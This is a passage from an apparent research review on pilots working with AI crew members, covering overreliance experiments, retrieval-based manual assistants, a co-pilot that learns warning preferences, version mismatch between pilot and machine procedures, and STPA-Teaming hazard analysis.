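Explaining how a machine works can even backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate mistakes. About half saw a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest saw one that also explained how it worked. People who got the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant better made them overconfident.

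Their pilot study with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. The reversal between the small trial and the larger one is a reason for caution about both. After a course on an AI crew member, it is still worth checking whether pilots catch its mistakes, not only whether they can describe how it works.

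### Information about the surroundings

Designers can show people the situation an AI is judging instead of explaining the AI itself. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this with an imaginary Mars landing. Participants decided whether to go ahead with a landing path, saw an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The AI was always right for 90 participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, but nobody told them this.

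Some participants saw only charts of the proposed path. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the weather near the landing site and the required entry angle, and some of this second group also had to answer questions about this information. When the 60%-accurate AI was wrong, participants with the extra information were significantly less likely to agree with it, but they still agreed in roughly 40% of those cases. Across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong, the extra information did not significantly affect final agreement.

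The information changed what people did when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the AI. The information also required more mental effort. Having participants rate each chart of the landing path as good, bad or uncertain had no significant effect on agreement.

The design favoured the extra information, because that information included the weather that caused the AI to fail. An AI crew member might fail for reasons that no display of weather, traffic or terrain would show, such as an old procedure in its training data. Participants also had unlimited time, whereas real crews often have very little.

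Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues used a setting closer to a cockpit in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. In a flight simulator, 28 people who were not pilots searched for hostile ships while an automated pilot flew. The simpler version of the automated pilot followed a set route, and the human had to steer it around danger. The more capable version avoided danger by itself, and the aircraft took less damage. Under heavy workload, 70.3% of participants answered a question about the situation correctly with the simpler version, and 44.4% did so with the more capable one.

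That drop may be partly due to the different questions participants answered. With the simpler version, they estimated the number of ships of one kind, and with the other they named the emptiest part of the search area. The failures of the avoidance function are more informative. Occasionally it could not find a safe path, and the automated pilot flew on into danger without a warning. The aircraft then took damage unless the participant noticed and steered away. An update that adds a protective function can thus give the human the new job of noticing when that function has stopped working.

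### Training the two together

Pilots who will fly together could train with the machine while it is still learning, so that each adapts to the other. Most of the evidence for this is about how the machine adapts. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent for a cooperative cooking game that adjusts to its partner based on the rounds they have just played. When the researchers suddenly swapped in a partner with different habits, the agent needed 3.67 rounds on average to adjust, and never more than six. The partners were programs with simple preferences, such as standing still or avoiding the dishes.

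*NestRL* (2026) trains agents in stages, each learning to work with the one before. One agent learned to wait until its partner had shown which of several conventions it was using. The next learned to act first and watch its partner's reaction. When the reaction showed that the two were using different conventions, this agent switched to its partner's convention in 61% of episodes, and it succeeded only in episodes where it had switched.

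Probing could help with version mismatch by letting a machine find out which edition of a procedure the pilot is using without access to a training record. But the rate of 61% would be far too low for a cockpit, and an unexpected action used as a probe could alarm the pilot. Asking a question would be safer. A machine that switched automatically would also adopt the pilot's edition even when a safety order had replaced it.

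The experiment by Solomon and colleagues came nearest to training a person and a machine together, since the agent changed in response to human corrections and the human then had to judge the result. But the agent chose from versions that the researchers had trained beforehand, and the participants had no task of their own to improve at. No one has yet shown that joint training produces a better crew than training the two separately and briefing them well. An airline would also face a practical obstacle, because a machine that had adapted to one pilot in training would have to fly with hundreds of others.

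### From games to crews

None of these experiments placed a qualified pilot beside an AI crew member and then updated one of them. The participants were mostly online workers and students. In the two largest experiments, they typically spent less than half an hour on the whole task, with a small bonus at stake. Pilots have years of training, written procedures and a habit of cross-checking, all of which should help them notice a change. They would also have far more experience with the old version, so they would have more to unlearn.

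Professional training should not inspire too much confidence either, given how often airline pilots fail to follow collision-avoidance commands correctly.

The finding most likely to carry over to the cockpit is that an update can hurt a team by changing where the machine makes errors. This requires only that people learn from experience when to trust a machine, as pilots certainly do with today's automation. The size of the harm would depend on how often the affected situations arise, how serious a mistake would be and whether the pilot has another way to find the answer. Players working with Marvin could always buy the correct answer. A pilot whose only crewmate is a machine has no such option and may never learn whether the machine's advice was right, for example after following its recommendation to divert.

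The comparison of documents with practice is weaker evidence because it found different habits but no clear difference in results. Airlines can use it mainly as a warning that people may need a flight or two before they can apply what they have read. Solomon and colleagues' finding about demonstrations has stronger statistical support and would be fairly cheap to test on crews. Pilots could fly a simulator with one release until they knew it well, then receive either a standard bulletin or a session on the situations where the next release differs most. The experiment should measure how they handle a rare case that the old release got right and the new one gets wrong.

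## Two cockpit assistants: one reads manuals, one learns from the pilot

Most experiments use games, but two research projects have come closer to an AI crew member. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have flown an assistant that searches aircraft manuals and suggests what to do in an emergency. Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology have built a simulated co-pilot that learns when a pilot wants a warning. Staff can change the Stanford assistant's advice by replacing its documents, while a pilot changes the simulated co-pilot's behaviour by responding to its warnings.

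### From a warning light to advice

When a warning light comes on, a pilot normally looks through checklists and manuals to find the cause. In *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, Beach describes an iPad assistant that searches these documents and returns guidance within seconds. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer based on them.

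Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *LeRAAT*, describe a similar tool that the same Stanford laboratory built for a flight simulator. The newer assistant may differ in detail, but LeRAAT shows how such a system works:

1. Before the flight, a program converts the manuals to text and cuts them into short, overlapping passages.
2. An encoder, a model trained for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
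3. When the pilot asks a question or a warning goes off, the tool makes a vector from that too and finds the ten passages whose vectors are closest.
4. It adds the flight data, the warning messages, the weather and a list of nearby runways.
5. A language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes a short recommendation from all of this material.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, they had a suspected fuel leak between Miami and San Francisco. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the approach to Seattle. The pilots particularly valued LeRAAT's comparison of nearby airports. Those who followed its advice resolved the problem faster than those who did not, but with only three pilots, the difference could easily be due to chance.

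They also asked for the tool to receive notices to pilots, which the prototype lacked. A pilot who had read the notices before departure could know that a runway was closed while the assistant recommended landing on it, though nobody has reported such a recommendation.

For the newer assistant, the Stanford team used a full-motion simulator to stage failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. Separately, 24 pilots from the Test Pilot School flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, with and without the assistant, so that the researchers could study its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. FlightGlobal reported in early 2026 that the team was still analysing the results. The team does not appear to have published them since, so it is not known whether the assistant helped. The team has meanwhile replaced the version used in the flights with one that speaks and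 can process images, so the results will apply to the older version.

The results may not be good. Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) gave one group of pilots short warnings tailored to their situation and another group a general voice assistant that could retrieve aviation knowledge. The pilots who got the warnings avoided most crashes, while those with the voice assistant "overwhelmingly failed". The Stanford assistant has a different interface, but pilots would still have to read or hear its answers while flying.

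### When the assistant has another edition of the manual

Suppose a checklist used to let pilots reset a failed generator twice, but a new edition allows only one reset because a second can cause overheating. This example and everything that follows from it are invented.

If the assistant's documents are older than the pilot's manual, it will recommend up to two resets. A pilot who remembers the change can ignore the second reset. But a pilot who has read about the change only once, and is dealing with the failure while flying in cloud, may well trust the text on the screen over a vague memory.

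If the documents are newer than the pilot's training, the assistant will recommend one reset to a pilot who learned two. The advice is right, but the pilot may reject it, having heard that language models invent things. The Stanford team worked hard to reduce invented answers, but the pilot still cannot tell from an unfamiliar instruction alone whether the model made it up or the manual has changed.

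Showing the original passage next to the advice, with its edition and date, would help in both cases. But the latest edition is not always the right one, because staff may load it before it takes effect, or it may apply only to aircraft with a certain modification. LeRAAT is designed to be easy to adapt to another aircraft type by swapping the documents, which also makes it easy to load the wrong set.

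The assistant's parts can also change separately. *AviationLLM* (2025), which describes a system for teaching aviation theory, presents it as an advantage that staff can update the documents without retraining the model. LeRAAT's designers can also replace GPT-4o with another model, and the advice may then change even though the manuals have not. A version check would therefore have to cover the documents, the model, and the encoder, whose vectors are not comparable with those from a different encoder.

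### Three sources of an outdated answer

When an assistant gives a pilot the old generator procedure, the pilot cannot tell where it came from. Engineers need to know the source because each one requires a different fix.

| Source | What went wrong | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | The current passage was in the store, but the search returned another. | Improve the search and filter by edition. | Observed in tests outside the cockpit |
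| Stale document | The store held only the old edition. | Load the new edition. | Inferred for cockpit assistants |
| Trained knowledge | The model relied on something it had learned in training. | Check the answer against the passage, or change the model. | Observed in a simulated cockpit, without a manual |

Retrieval errors are likely when the store contains both editions. Search tools commonly rank passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

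similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question vector and d is the passage vector. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so they get almost identical scores. Similarly, a question about how often to reset the generator would match the old and new checklists about equally well. The search might return either one, or return both and leave the language model to choose.

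*VersionRAG* (2025) addresses this by recording which version each passage belongs to and searching only the relevant one. This improved on ordinary retrieval by 21 to 47 points on non-aviation documents. It also handles changes that the documents don't mention. In one set of software documentation, every version from a certain release onwards described a feature that the previous version did not, but no page recorded when the feature had arrived. An ordinary search would miss such a change. If a pilot asked what had changed since last month, an assistant would have to compare the two editions of the manual.

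*VersionRAG* makes a good case for filtering, but a filter helps only if the passages are labelled correctly and the assistant knows which edition applies to this aircraft today. Better retrieval still seems the right place to start. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) cites evaluations in which many wrong or incomplete answers came from poor retrieval rather than the model's writing.

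### Knowledge left over from training

Language models also learn about flying from their training data, which may include old manuals and manuals for other aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 12 models could do with this knowledge alone, without access to the emergency procedures. The models acted as the pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, reading instruments and setting switches in 73 emergencies on two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. An attempt succeeded only if the model met every goal taken from the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of attempts.

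The researchers reviewed 557 failed attempts by four of the models. In 39.1% of them, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook. For instance, one model left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power after a fire, because the fire procedure had included switching it off. Several models repeated the same mistaken reasons, which were plausible as general knowledge but wrong for that aircraft.

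GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of attempts at the kinds of emergency where these shared reasons occurred, compared with 80% on a group of tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models. So a more capable model may improve a great deal overall and still apply a general habit where a particular aircraft needs something else.

This is good evidence that training can leave a model with the wrong procedure. It does not show whether the model would still use that procedure when given the correct page, which is what matters for an assistant with retrieval. Retraining the model to fix the error has risks too, since the paper on drone rules cites research in which updating a model damaged its existing knowledge.

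The models were also inconsistent. In 30.6% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some of its three attempts and not on others. A pilot who saw an assistant handle a failure correctly in the simulator could not be sure that the same version would do so again in flight.

Engineers could tell the three sources of error apart by saving the retrieved passages and their editions with every answer. If the current passage was in the store but wasn't retrieved, the search failed. If it wasn't in the store, nobody had loaded it. If the model received the passage and contradicted it, the model made the error.

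### A co-pilot that learns when to warn

The simulated co-pilot came from Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS), a NASA-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2023. Its engineers built the agent in Soar, a rule-based agent framework loosely modelled on human reasoning. In each cycle, Soar proposes possible actions, rates them and carries out the highest-rated one.

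The AI co-pilot assists the pilot of a passenger aircraft that takes off vertically and flies into a city. Tall buildings can distort GPS signals there, so the co-pilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor (lidar) and an inertial sensor, which tracks the aircraft's movements. If the GPS position differs from the others, the co-pilot can warn the pilot, who agrees or disagrees that GPS is unreliable.

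Pilots differ in how small an error they want to hear about, so the engineers let the agent learn this. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that divides errors into four ranges. The agent never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In the two ranges between, it learns from feedback, gaining a point when its decision matches the pilot's preference and losing one when it does not. These trials used a script in place of a human pilot.

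Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, report on the project's earlier learning experiment. Over 50 trials, the agent's value for giving a warning settled at about 1.70 and its value for staying silent at about −1.60, both after some 35 trials. A simplified learning rule shows why values settle at all:

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

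Suppose a, the learning rate, is 0.1, the starting value is 0 and every reward is 1. The first reward raises the value by 0.1. Each later reward adds less, because it closes only a tenth of the remaining gap between the value and 1. After 35 rewards the value is 0.975 (1 − 0.9³⁵), and further rewards hardly change it. The project's values went above 1, probably because its learning policies changed the size of the rewards.

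The values could settle like this because the script always gave the same answer. A real pilot might reject a warning during a busy landing and welcome the same warning in cruise. The engineers found that the agent gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different phases of flight and types of error. But this divides the feedback among more values, so each takes longer to learn.

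The result also depended on the starting values. Two features of this kind of learning probably explain why. The starting value's influence fades only gradually, and with a learning rate of 0.1 about 35% of it remains after ten rewards. The agent also uses its current values to decide what to try. One policy the engineers tested, the Boltzmann policy, works like this:

chance of warning = e^(W/T) ÷ (e^(W/T) + e^(S/T))

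W is the value of warning, S is the value of silence, and T is a "temperature". A higher T makes the agent experiment more. If W starts at −1, S at 1 and T at 0.5, the agent will at first warn in fewer than 2% of trials, so it will learn little about warnings until its preference for silence weakens.

The engineers decided when to stop training by watching whether the values had levelled off, a decision Neogi and colleagues call "more an art than a science". Different starting values or another stopping rule could therefore leave the agent with a different warning threshold, even with the same pilot.

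The later version learned about all three sensors, and Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that it adapted successfully to the pilot's preferences. According to their table, however, the pilot wanted warnings about small lidar errors but not about small errors of the inertial sensor. The scores they quote from the display suggest that the agent had learned the opposite for both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such an agent settles on a preference than that this preference matches the pilot's.

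### What the next pilot inherits

When another pilot takes over the aircraft, an airline would have to decide whether to keep the learned values, reset them or load a separate profile for each pilot. Ganeriwala and colleagues leave adaptation to different pilots for future work. No second pilot has used the agent, so the risks of a handover are inferred from its design.

If the airline keeps the values, the new pilot gets an assistant suited to another pilot. Unwanted warnings would be annoying but fairly easy to correct. Under the simplified rule, a value of 1 falls below zero after seven rejections, though these may take years to accumulate if the sensor rarely fails.

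Missing warnings are worse because a real pilot can't reject a warning that never appears, whereas the training script also marked the agent down for staying silent when it should have warned. If the previous pilot taught the agent to ignore moderate GPS errors, the next pilot may never find out.

The display reduces this risk by showing a bar beside each sensor, with the error levels that trigger a warning in red and those that do not in green. A new pilot could check the bars before departure, much as pilots check other settings, and change any that do not suit. Two aircraft with identical software could have learned different thresholds, so a software version number would not reveal the difference.

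Resetting the values avoids inheritance but discards what the agent has learned, and the pilot has to begin again from the same starting values that influenced the earlier result. The airline could instead transfer each pilot's profile from one aircraft to the next, but it would have to decide whether an old profile is still valid after a software update.

An agent that learns from one pilot can also learn that pilot's mistakes, even if nobody else ever flies the aircraft. Suppose a bulletin tells pilots to distrust GPS sooner near tall buildings, and one pilot misses it. That pilot will keep rejecting early warnings, and the agent will learn to stop giving them. Both will then follow the old rule, and the agent can no longer provide the second opinion that would have exposed the mistake. The fixed safety range limits the harm because the agent always warns about large errors, whatever the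 pilot has taught it.

### What the proofs assume about the pilot

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) verified an earlier version of the co-pilot, which did not learn. They modelled the pilot, the agent and the sensors as components, each with a list of guarantees about its behaviour, and proved nine properties of the whole team from those guarantees. They then translated the agent's program for a model checker and checked the program itself. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* also describes this translation.

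One of the nine properties is that the team keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. Another is that the team uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the agent, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

The requirements specified for the pilot include answering every message about an unreliable sensor. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot really impose requirements on a person, and state that the proved properties hold for the team only if both the agent and the pilot behave as specified. The proofs do not require the pilot's answer to be correct. A pilot who disagrees because of an outdated manual still meets the requirement, and the aircraft goes on using the bad sensor.

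Ganeriwala and colleagues later examined what happens if the pilot does not answer. The analysis tool found a failure in only two steps. The sensor in use became unreliable while another was working, the pilot said nothing, and the aircraft kept using the unreliable one. In the simulated cockpit, the agent can now change sensors itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. A pilot who was busy during those seconds would then have to notice that the sensor had changed.

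The proofs cover the learning only partly. Neogi and colleagues report that the project proved each requirement for the learning version too. However, Ganeriwala and colleagues' model of the whole team includes the exchange of warnings and answers but not the algorithm that learns from them. Their requirements specify what the agent must do in the normal and safety ranges, but do not establish that the preferences it learns between those ranges match the pilot's.

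The verification was still useful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors it uncovered in the agent, the requirements and the translation. In one, the agent overlooked the pilot's answer to a warning. In another, it did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, although the model of the team required this check. The engineers had developed the model and the agent in parallel, and a mismatch had arisen between the two before any pilot was involved.

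### Assistants in late 2026

Manufacturers are bringing AI into several kinds of cockpit. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) counts more than a dozen companies developing such products, including Merlin in Boston. The business jet maker SyberJet has announced a cockpit system with six touchscreens and automation designed for a single pilot (Ryan, 2026, *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*). Dassault has flown two AI algorithms in the cockpit of its Rafale fighter and is aiming for a version of the aircraft due in the 2030s (AirPro News, 2026, *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter*). The European project DARWIN had already completed its first crewed flights with a digital co-pilot in simulated emergencies (DLR, 2025, *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*).

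It is unclear how these makers will tell pilots what an update has changed. The question is most urgent for assistants that work from manuals, which Airbus is now considering. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI developer Mistral in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* names those two areas as the first applications. Airbus also writes its aircraft manuals, so it could release a new edition to pilots and to an assistant on the same day. But airlines adapt those manuals to their own procedures, and each airline would have to add its changes to the assistant too.

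## A hazard analysis for teams of people and machines

In their 2018 analysis of the landing gear, Alves and colleagues called for an extended form of STPA for crews in which both the pilot and the machine can judge and plan. Researchers at MIT and NASA have since developed one, STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to examine the commands of several controllers in combination, so they can find dangers that arise even when each controller acts reasonably.

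Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, explain that standard STPA gives analysts little help with the kind of teamwork found between two pilots. An autopilot controls only the aircraft, while the pilot sets its goal, supervises it and steps in when necessary. Two pilots, by contrast, agree on roles and change them during the flight, keep track of what the other knows, and check the results of each other's actions. Designers now want machines to do some of this.

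### How the members are connected

Kopeikin and colleagues describe the connection between any two controllers, whether people or machines, along seven dimensions. The last column below illustrates these dimensions for the crew in this case.

| Dimension | Options | A pilot and an AI crew member |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Two people, a person and a machine, two machines | A person and a machine |
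| Hierarchy | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, a mix | A mix, if the machine may refuse some orders |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial, mixed | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | Connected while both are working |
| Information exchange | None, observation, messages | Observation and messages |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Mostly prescribed by the airline's procedures |
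| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Somewhere between the two |

The information that crew members exchange determines how early they can discover a version mismatch. Members who exchange nothing have to predict each other's behaviour, and they cannot tell when a prediction based on last month's procedure is wrong. If they can observe each other, they can notice the difference once one of them acts or fails to act, as when the wheels stay up at 2,500 feet. Messages can reveal it sooner, but only if a designer has provided a message that includes the edition of the procedure. The messages between the two TCAS computers at Überlingen, for example, did not indicate which rule the Tupolev's crew would follow.

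Developmental origins concern whether designers developed the two controllers to work together. The TCAS computers had a common design, whereas the US fighters and helicopters over Iraq in 1994 met in the field with radios that no longer matched. An AI crew member and its pilot would probably start close to the TCAS case, because engineers would develop the machine and the pilot's course for the same aircraft. Each update that reached only one of them would then move the pair towards the Iraq case. An analyst who classifies the crew at the design stage should therefore recheck the classification after major updates.

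### What happens within the team

In addition to the seven dimensions of a team's structure, Kopeikin and colleagues define nine dynamics, which describe how its members work together. The cockpit examples here are again illustrations.

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Pilot and machine have matching pictures of the flight and of each other's tasks. |
| Lateral coordination | Two members at the same level arrange their actions directly, without a supervisor. |
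| Mutually closing control loops | The machine lowers the gear and the pilot checks that it has locked. |
| Shared authority | Either member may retract the flaps. |
| Transfer of authority | The pilot hands the controls to the machine. |
| Dynamic authority | The machine may change the route in cruise but not on the approach. |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The machine takes command if the pilot becomes incapacitated. |
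| Dynamic membership | A second pilot returns from a rest period. |
| Dynamic connectivity | The data link to a helper on the ground fails. |

Version mismatch directly disturbs cognitive alignment. In Kopeikin and colleagues' general team diagram, each controller has models of the process it controls, its environment and its collaborators. The machine's model of the pilot includes what the pilot is predicted to do. No sensor can detect that a pilot's procedure is out of date. But if the machine's predictions are based on the current edition and the pilot has an older one, its model of the pilot is wrong, and the analyst can ask what feedback would correct it.

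A crew can agree and still be unsafe, since both members may be using the same outdated rule. An analyst therefore has to compare what each member knows with the current procedure as well as with what the other knows.

### The 101 interactions

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the literature to see which of these features occur in aerospace. The interactions included flight formations, drone light shows, swarms of uncrewed aircraft, and a ground station that assists a lone airline pilot. Some systems were in service, and others were prototypes or concepts.

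The researchers found designs with each of the nine dynamics. Systems that had not yet entered service tended to have more of these dynamics than systems that had. If that held generally, analysts would have the least operating experience with the most complicated teams.

The sample cannot establish that, however. According to Neogi and colleagues, the MIT team found most of the systems while reviewing research on teaming, and the set does not necessarily represent aerospace as a whole. Papers on teaming tend to feature machines with elaborate team behaviour, and engineers may drop some of a concept's proposed abilities before it flies. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how common each dynamic is. But designers are evidently proposing all nine, so an analyst has good enough reason to check for all nine.

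### Combining the commands

An STPA-Teaming analysis begins with a diagram that has a separate box for each team member. The analyst draws the commands, messages and observations that pass between them and marks where the nine dynamics occur.

At this step in STPA-Teaming, the analyst asks which members give which commands and in what circumstances the combination would be dangerous, whereas in ordinary STPA the analyst takes one controller's commands one at a time. If a pilot and a machine can each give or withhold two commands, there are 16 combinations (2⁴). Kopeikin and colleagues use a second table for timing, with eight rows for the same small team. In one row, for example, the first member starts one command before the second member ends the other.

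Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis from 2024, lists four problems that this search should uncover:

- Gaps, when nobody gives a command that the aircraft needs.
- Overlaps, when two members both act on the same thing.
- Transfers, when a handover goes wrong, for instance because one member lets go before the other has taken over.
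- Mismatches in authority, when the members' powers do not fit their duties or each other.

Neogi and colleagues describe one such mismatch, in which one member has the authority to act but another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible member then has the extra work of monitoring the first. Their example is an automatic hover mode for an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. Depending on how the mode engages, the pilot may have to keep checking the displays to know what the aircraft is doing.

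The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, because n members with m commands each have 2^(n × m) of them. A pilot, a machine and an independent monitor that could each give five commands would have 32,768 combinations (2¹⁵), even without considering timing. Kopeikin therefore developed an algorithm that uses abstraction to limit the growth and automates part of the work.

An example with two commands shows the effect of abstraction. The analyst first treats the crew as a single controller and asks only whether someone gives each command.

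| What the crew does as a whole | Detailed combinations |
|---|---|
| Gives neither command | 1 |
| Gives only the first | 3 |
| Gives only the second | 3 |
| Gives both | 9 |

Each command given can come from the pilot, the machine or both, so the rows contain 1, 3, 3 and 3 × 3 combinations. If only the second row is dangerous, the analyst has to examine three combinations in detail instead of 16.

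This shortcut can hide an overlap, because at this level a command from both members looks the same as a command from one. Neogi and colleagues make the related point that refining the analysis with the nine dynamics exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would otherwise remove. The analyst has to decide when to analyse in more detail, and the results don't show when that decision was wrong.

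The analyst looks for the causes of each remaining unsafe combination in four steps. The first is to work out how each member could have arrived at its part of the combination. The analyst then looks for causes within each member, then in the way the members collaborate, and finally for any other causes. The analyst treats faults in the aircraft or its sensors much as in ordinary STPA.

An earlier STPA study of a drone fleet, which Kopeikin and colleagues cite, shows how hazards can arise between team members. A human operator had to approve plans from an automated fleet controller, and might approve a plan too late, when it no longer served the mission. One possible cause was that the controller revised its plan so often that the operator never finished reviewing it. This could happen without a fault in either the operator or the controller. A pilot who gets revised procedures faster than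 he or she can study them would be in a similar position.

### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Kopeikin's main case study was a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already been through a hazard analysis. STPA-Teaming added causes that the first analysis had missed, because it looked at collaboration, which earlier analysts had not examined systematically. Neogi and colleagues, who report several applications of this kind, say that they focused on how the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft carried out shared mission tasks. The analysts listed sets of commands that could together lead to a hazardous state, then related them to one or more of the nine dynamics.

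This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Any second analysis of a system is likely to find something new, particularly if the analyst can consult the first. Engineers also cannot tell from a longer list of causes which ones matter. A more convincing test would be to give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one team using ordinary STPA and the other using the extension.

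Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applies the method to a different sort of problem, aircraft that exchange data by laser. The beam needs a clear line of sight and precise aim, so the aircraft must coordinate while they manoeuvre. Bishop found that flaws in this coordination, as well as failed components, could break the link. The system was still an early concept, so designers could use the results before they had settled its architecture. But Leveson supervised both theses, and neither shows how well the method works for analysts who learned it from a manual.

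### A revised go-around

The following example is invented for this report. As they climb away in a go-around, the crew reduce drag by retracting the flaps one step and raising the landing gear. Under an airline's old procedure, the pilot retracts the flaps and the machine raises the gear. The airline swaps these tasks and loads the new procedure into the machine on Monday, but doesn't brief the pilot until Friday. On Wednesday the crew have to go around, and the pilot and the machine could both retract the flaps while neither raises the gear.

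| Procedure in use | Who retracts the flaps | Who raises the gear |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the old one | Pilot | Machine |
| Both use the new one | Machine | Pilot |
| Machine uses the new one, pilot the old | Both | Nobody |
| Pilot uses the new one, machine the old | Nobody | Both |

On Wednesday the third row applies, so one swap has produced an overlap (the flaps) and a gap (the landing gear). If each flap command retracts the flaps by a further step, the aircraft loses too much lift while it is low and slow. The gear stays down and slows the climb.

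The situation in the fourth row is less dangerous. Raising the gear twice has no further effect. The flaps stay at their landing setting, so the climb is poorer, but the aircraft does not suddenly lose lift. If the airline cannot update pilot and machine together, it would do better in this case to brief the pilot first.

An analyst using STPA-Teaming would first draw the pilot and the machine, each with a model of the aircraft and a model of the other. Both models of the aircraft are correct. The pilot's model of the machine is wrong because the pilot expects the machine to raise the gear. If the machine's model of the pilot represents the pilot as knowing the new procedure, that model is wrong too.

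The analyst then considers the commands. At the level of the whole crew, Wednesday's case appears as "flaps retracted, gear not raised". This is dangerous if the aircraft must clear high ground, so the analyst expands it and finds the combination in which both members retract the flaps. If the pilot notices the gear and raises it, however, the crew as a whole has given both commands, as in a normal go-around. An analyst who dismissed that case as safe would overlook the double retraction, which occurs in three of its nine detailed combinations.

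The hazard also depends on timing. If the machine moves the flaps several seconds before the pilot reaches for the lever, the pilot may notice and stop, but if they act at almost the same time, neither has time to respond to the other.

A good analyst could find the missing gear command with ordinary STPA. The flap hazard is harder to find, because each command to retract the flaps follows the procedure that the crew member giving it has learned, and is dangerous only in combination with the other command.

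The fault is in the release process. The airline assumed that pilots would know about the change by the time they needed it, and the pilot and the AI each followed their own procedure. Poh (2025), in *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, argues that engineers should identify the assumptions behind a design and make sure they stay valid after the system enters service, and demonstrates this on an air traffic system for urban air taxis. Here, one such assumption is that the pilot has had the briefing, which somebody could check before every flight.

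Relying on the crew to catch the error by monitoring each other would be risky. Neogi and colleagues report a computer simulation at Penn State of a drone delivery service with five vehicles, 60 flights in a day and one battery that was wearing out. No form of monitoring detected the bad battery perfectly. Accuracy depended heavily on which team members had which information and when they checked, and the checks added work. Pilots rarely go around and have a lot to do when they do, so they may well check too late.

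The analysis could lead to three requirements that engineers can test:

1. The machine must keep using the old go-around procedure until the airline's records show that the pilot on duty has had the briefing on the new one. Engineers load the new procedure, enter the records of briefed and unbriefed pilots, and check which procedure the machine follows.
2. Before every approach, the machine must announce who will move the flaps and who will move the gear in a go-around, and obtain the pilot's agreement. Researchers try this in a simulator with pilots who know only the old procedure, and count how many notice the difference.
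3. During a go-around, the flaps must retract by only one step until the aircraft is fast enough for the next, however many commands arrive. Engineers send two commands in either order, at intervals from zero to ten seconds.

The flap limit would work even if the training records were wrong, but it does not cover the gear. The announcement covers both flaps and gear, but a pilot who has heard it on several hundred approaches might agree without listening. Delaying the change until the pilot has been briefed prevents the mismatch, provided the change is not urgent and the pilot remembers the briefing under pressure.

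### Other extensions and an earlier start

STPA-Coordination is an older extension of STPA, also from MIT, for decision-makers who depend on each other. Analysts examine the commands using nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These overlap with the nine dynamics in STPA-Teaming, but the two lists differ.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues applied STPA-Coordination to a Norwegian military course for drone operators (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). The five-day course combined a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators managed up to three drones and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages and instructors' comments, and analysed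 one examination session from February 2024 in detail.

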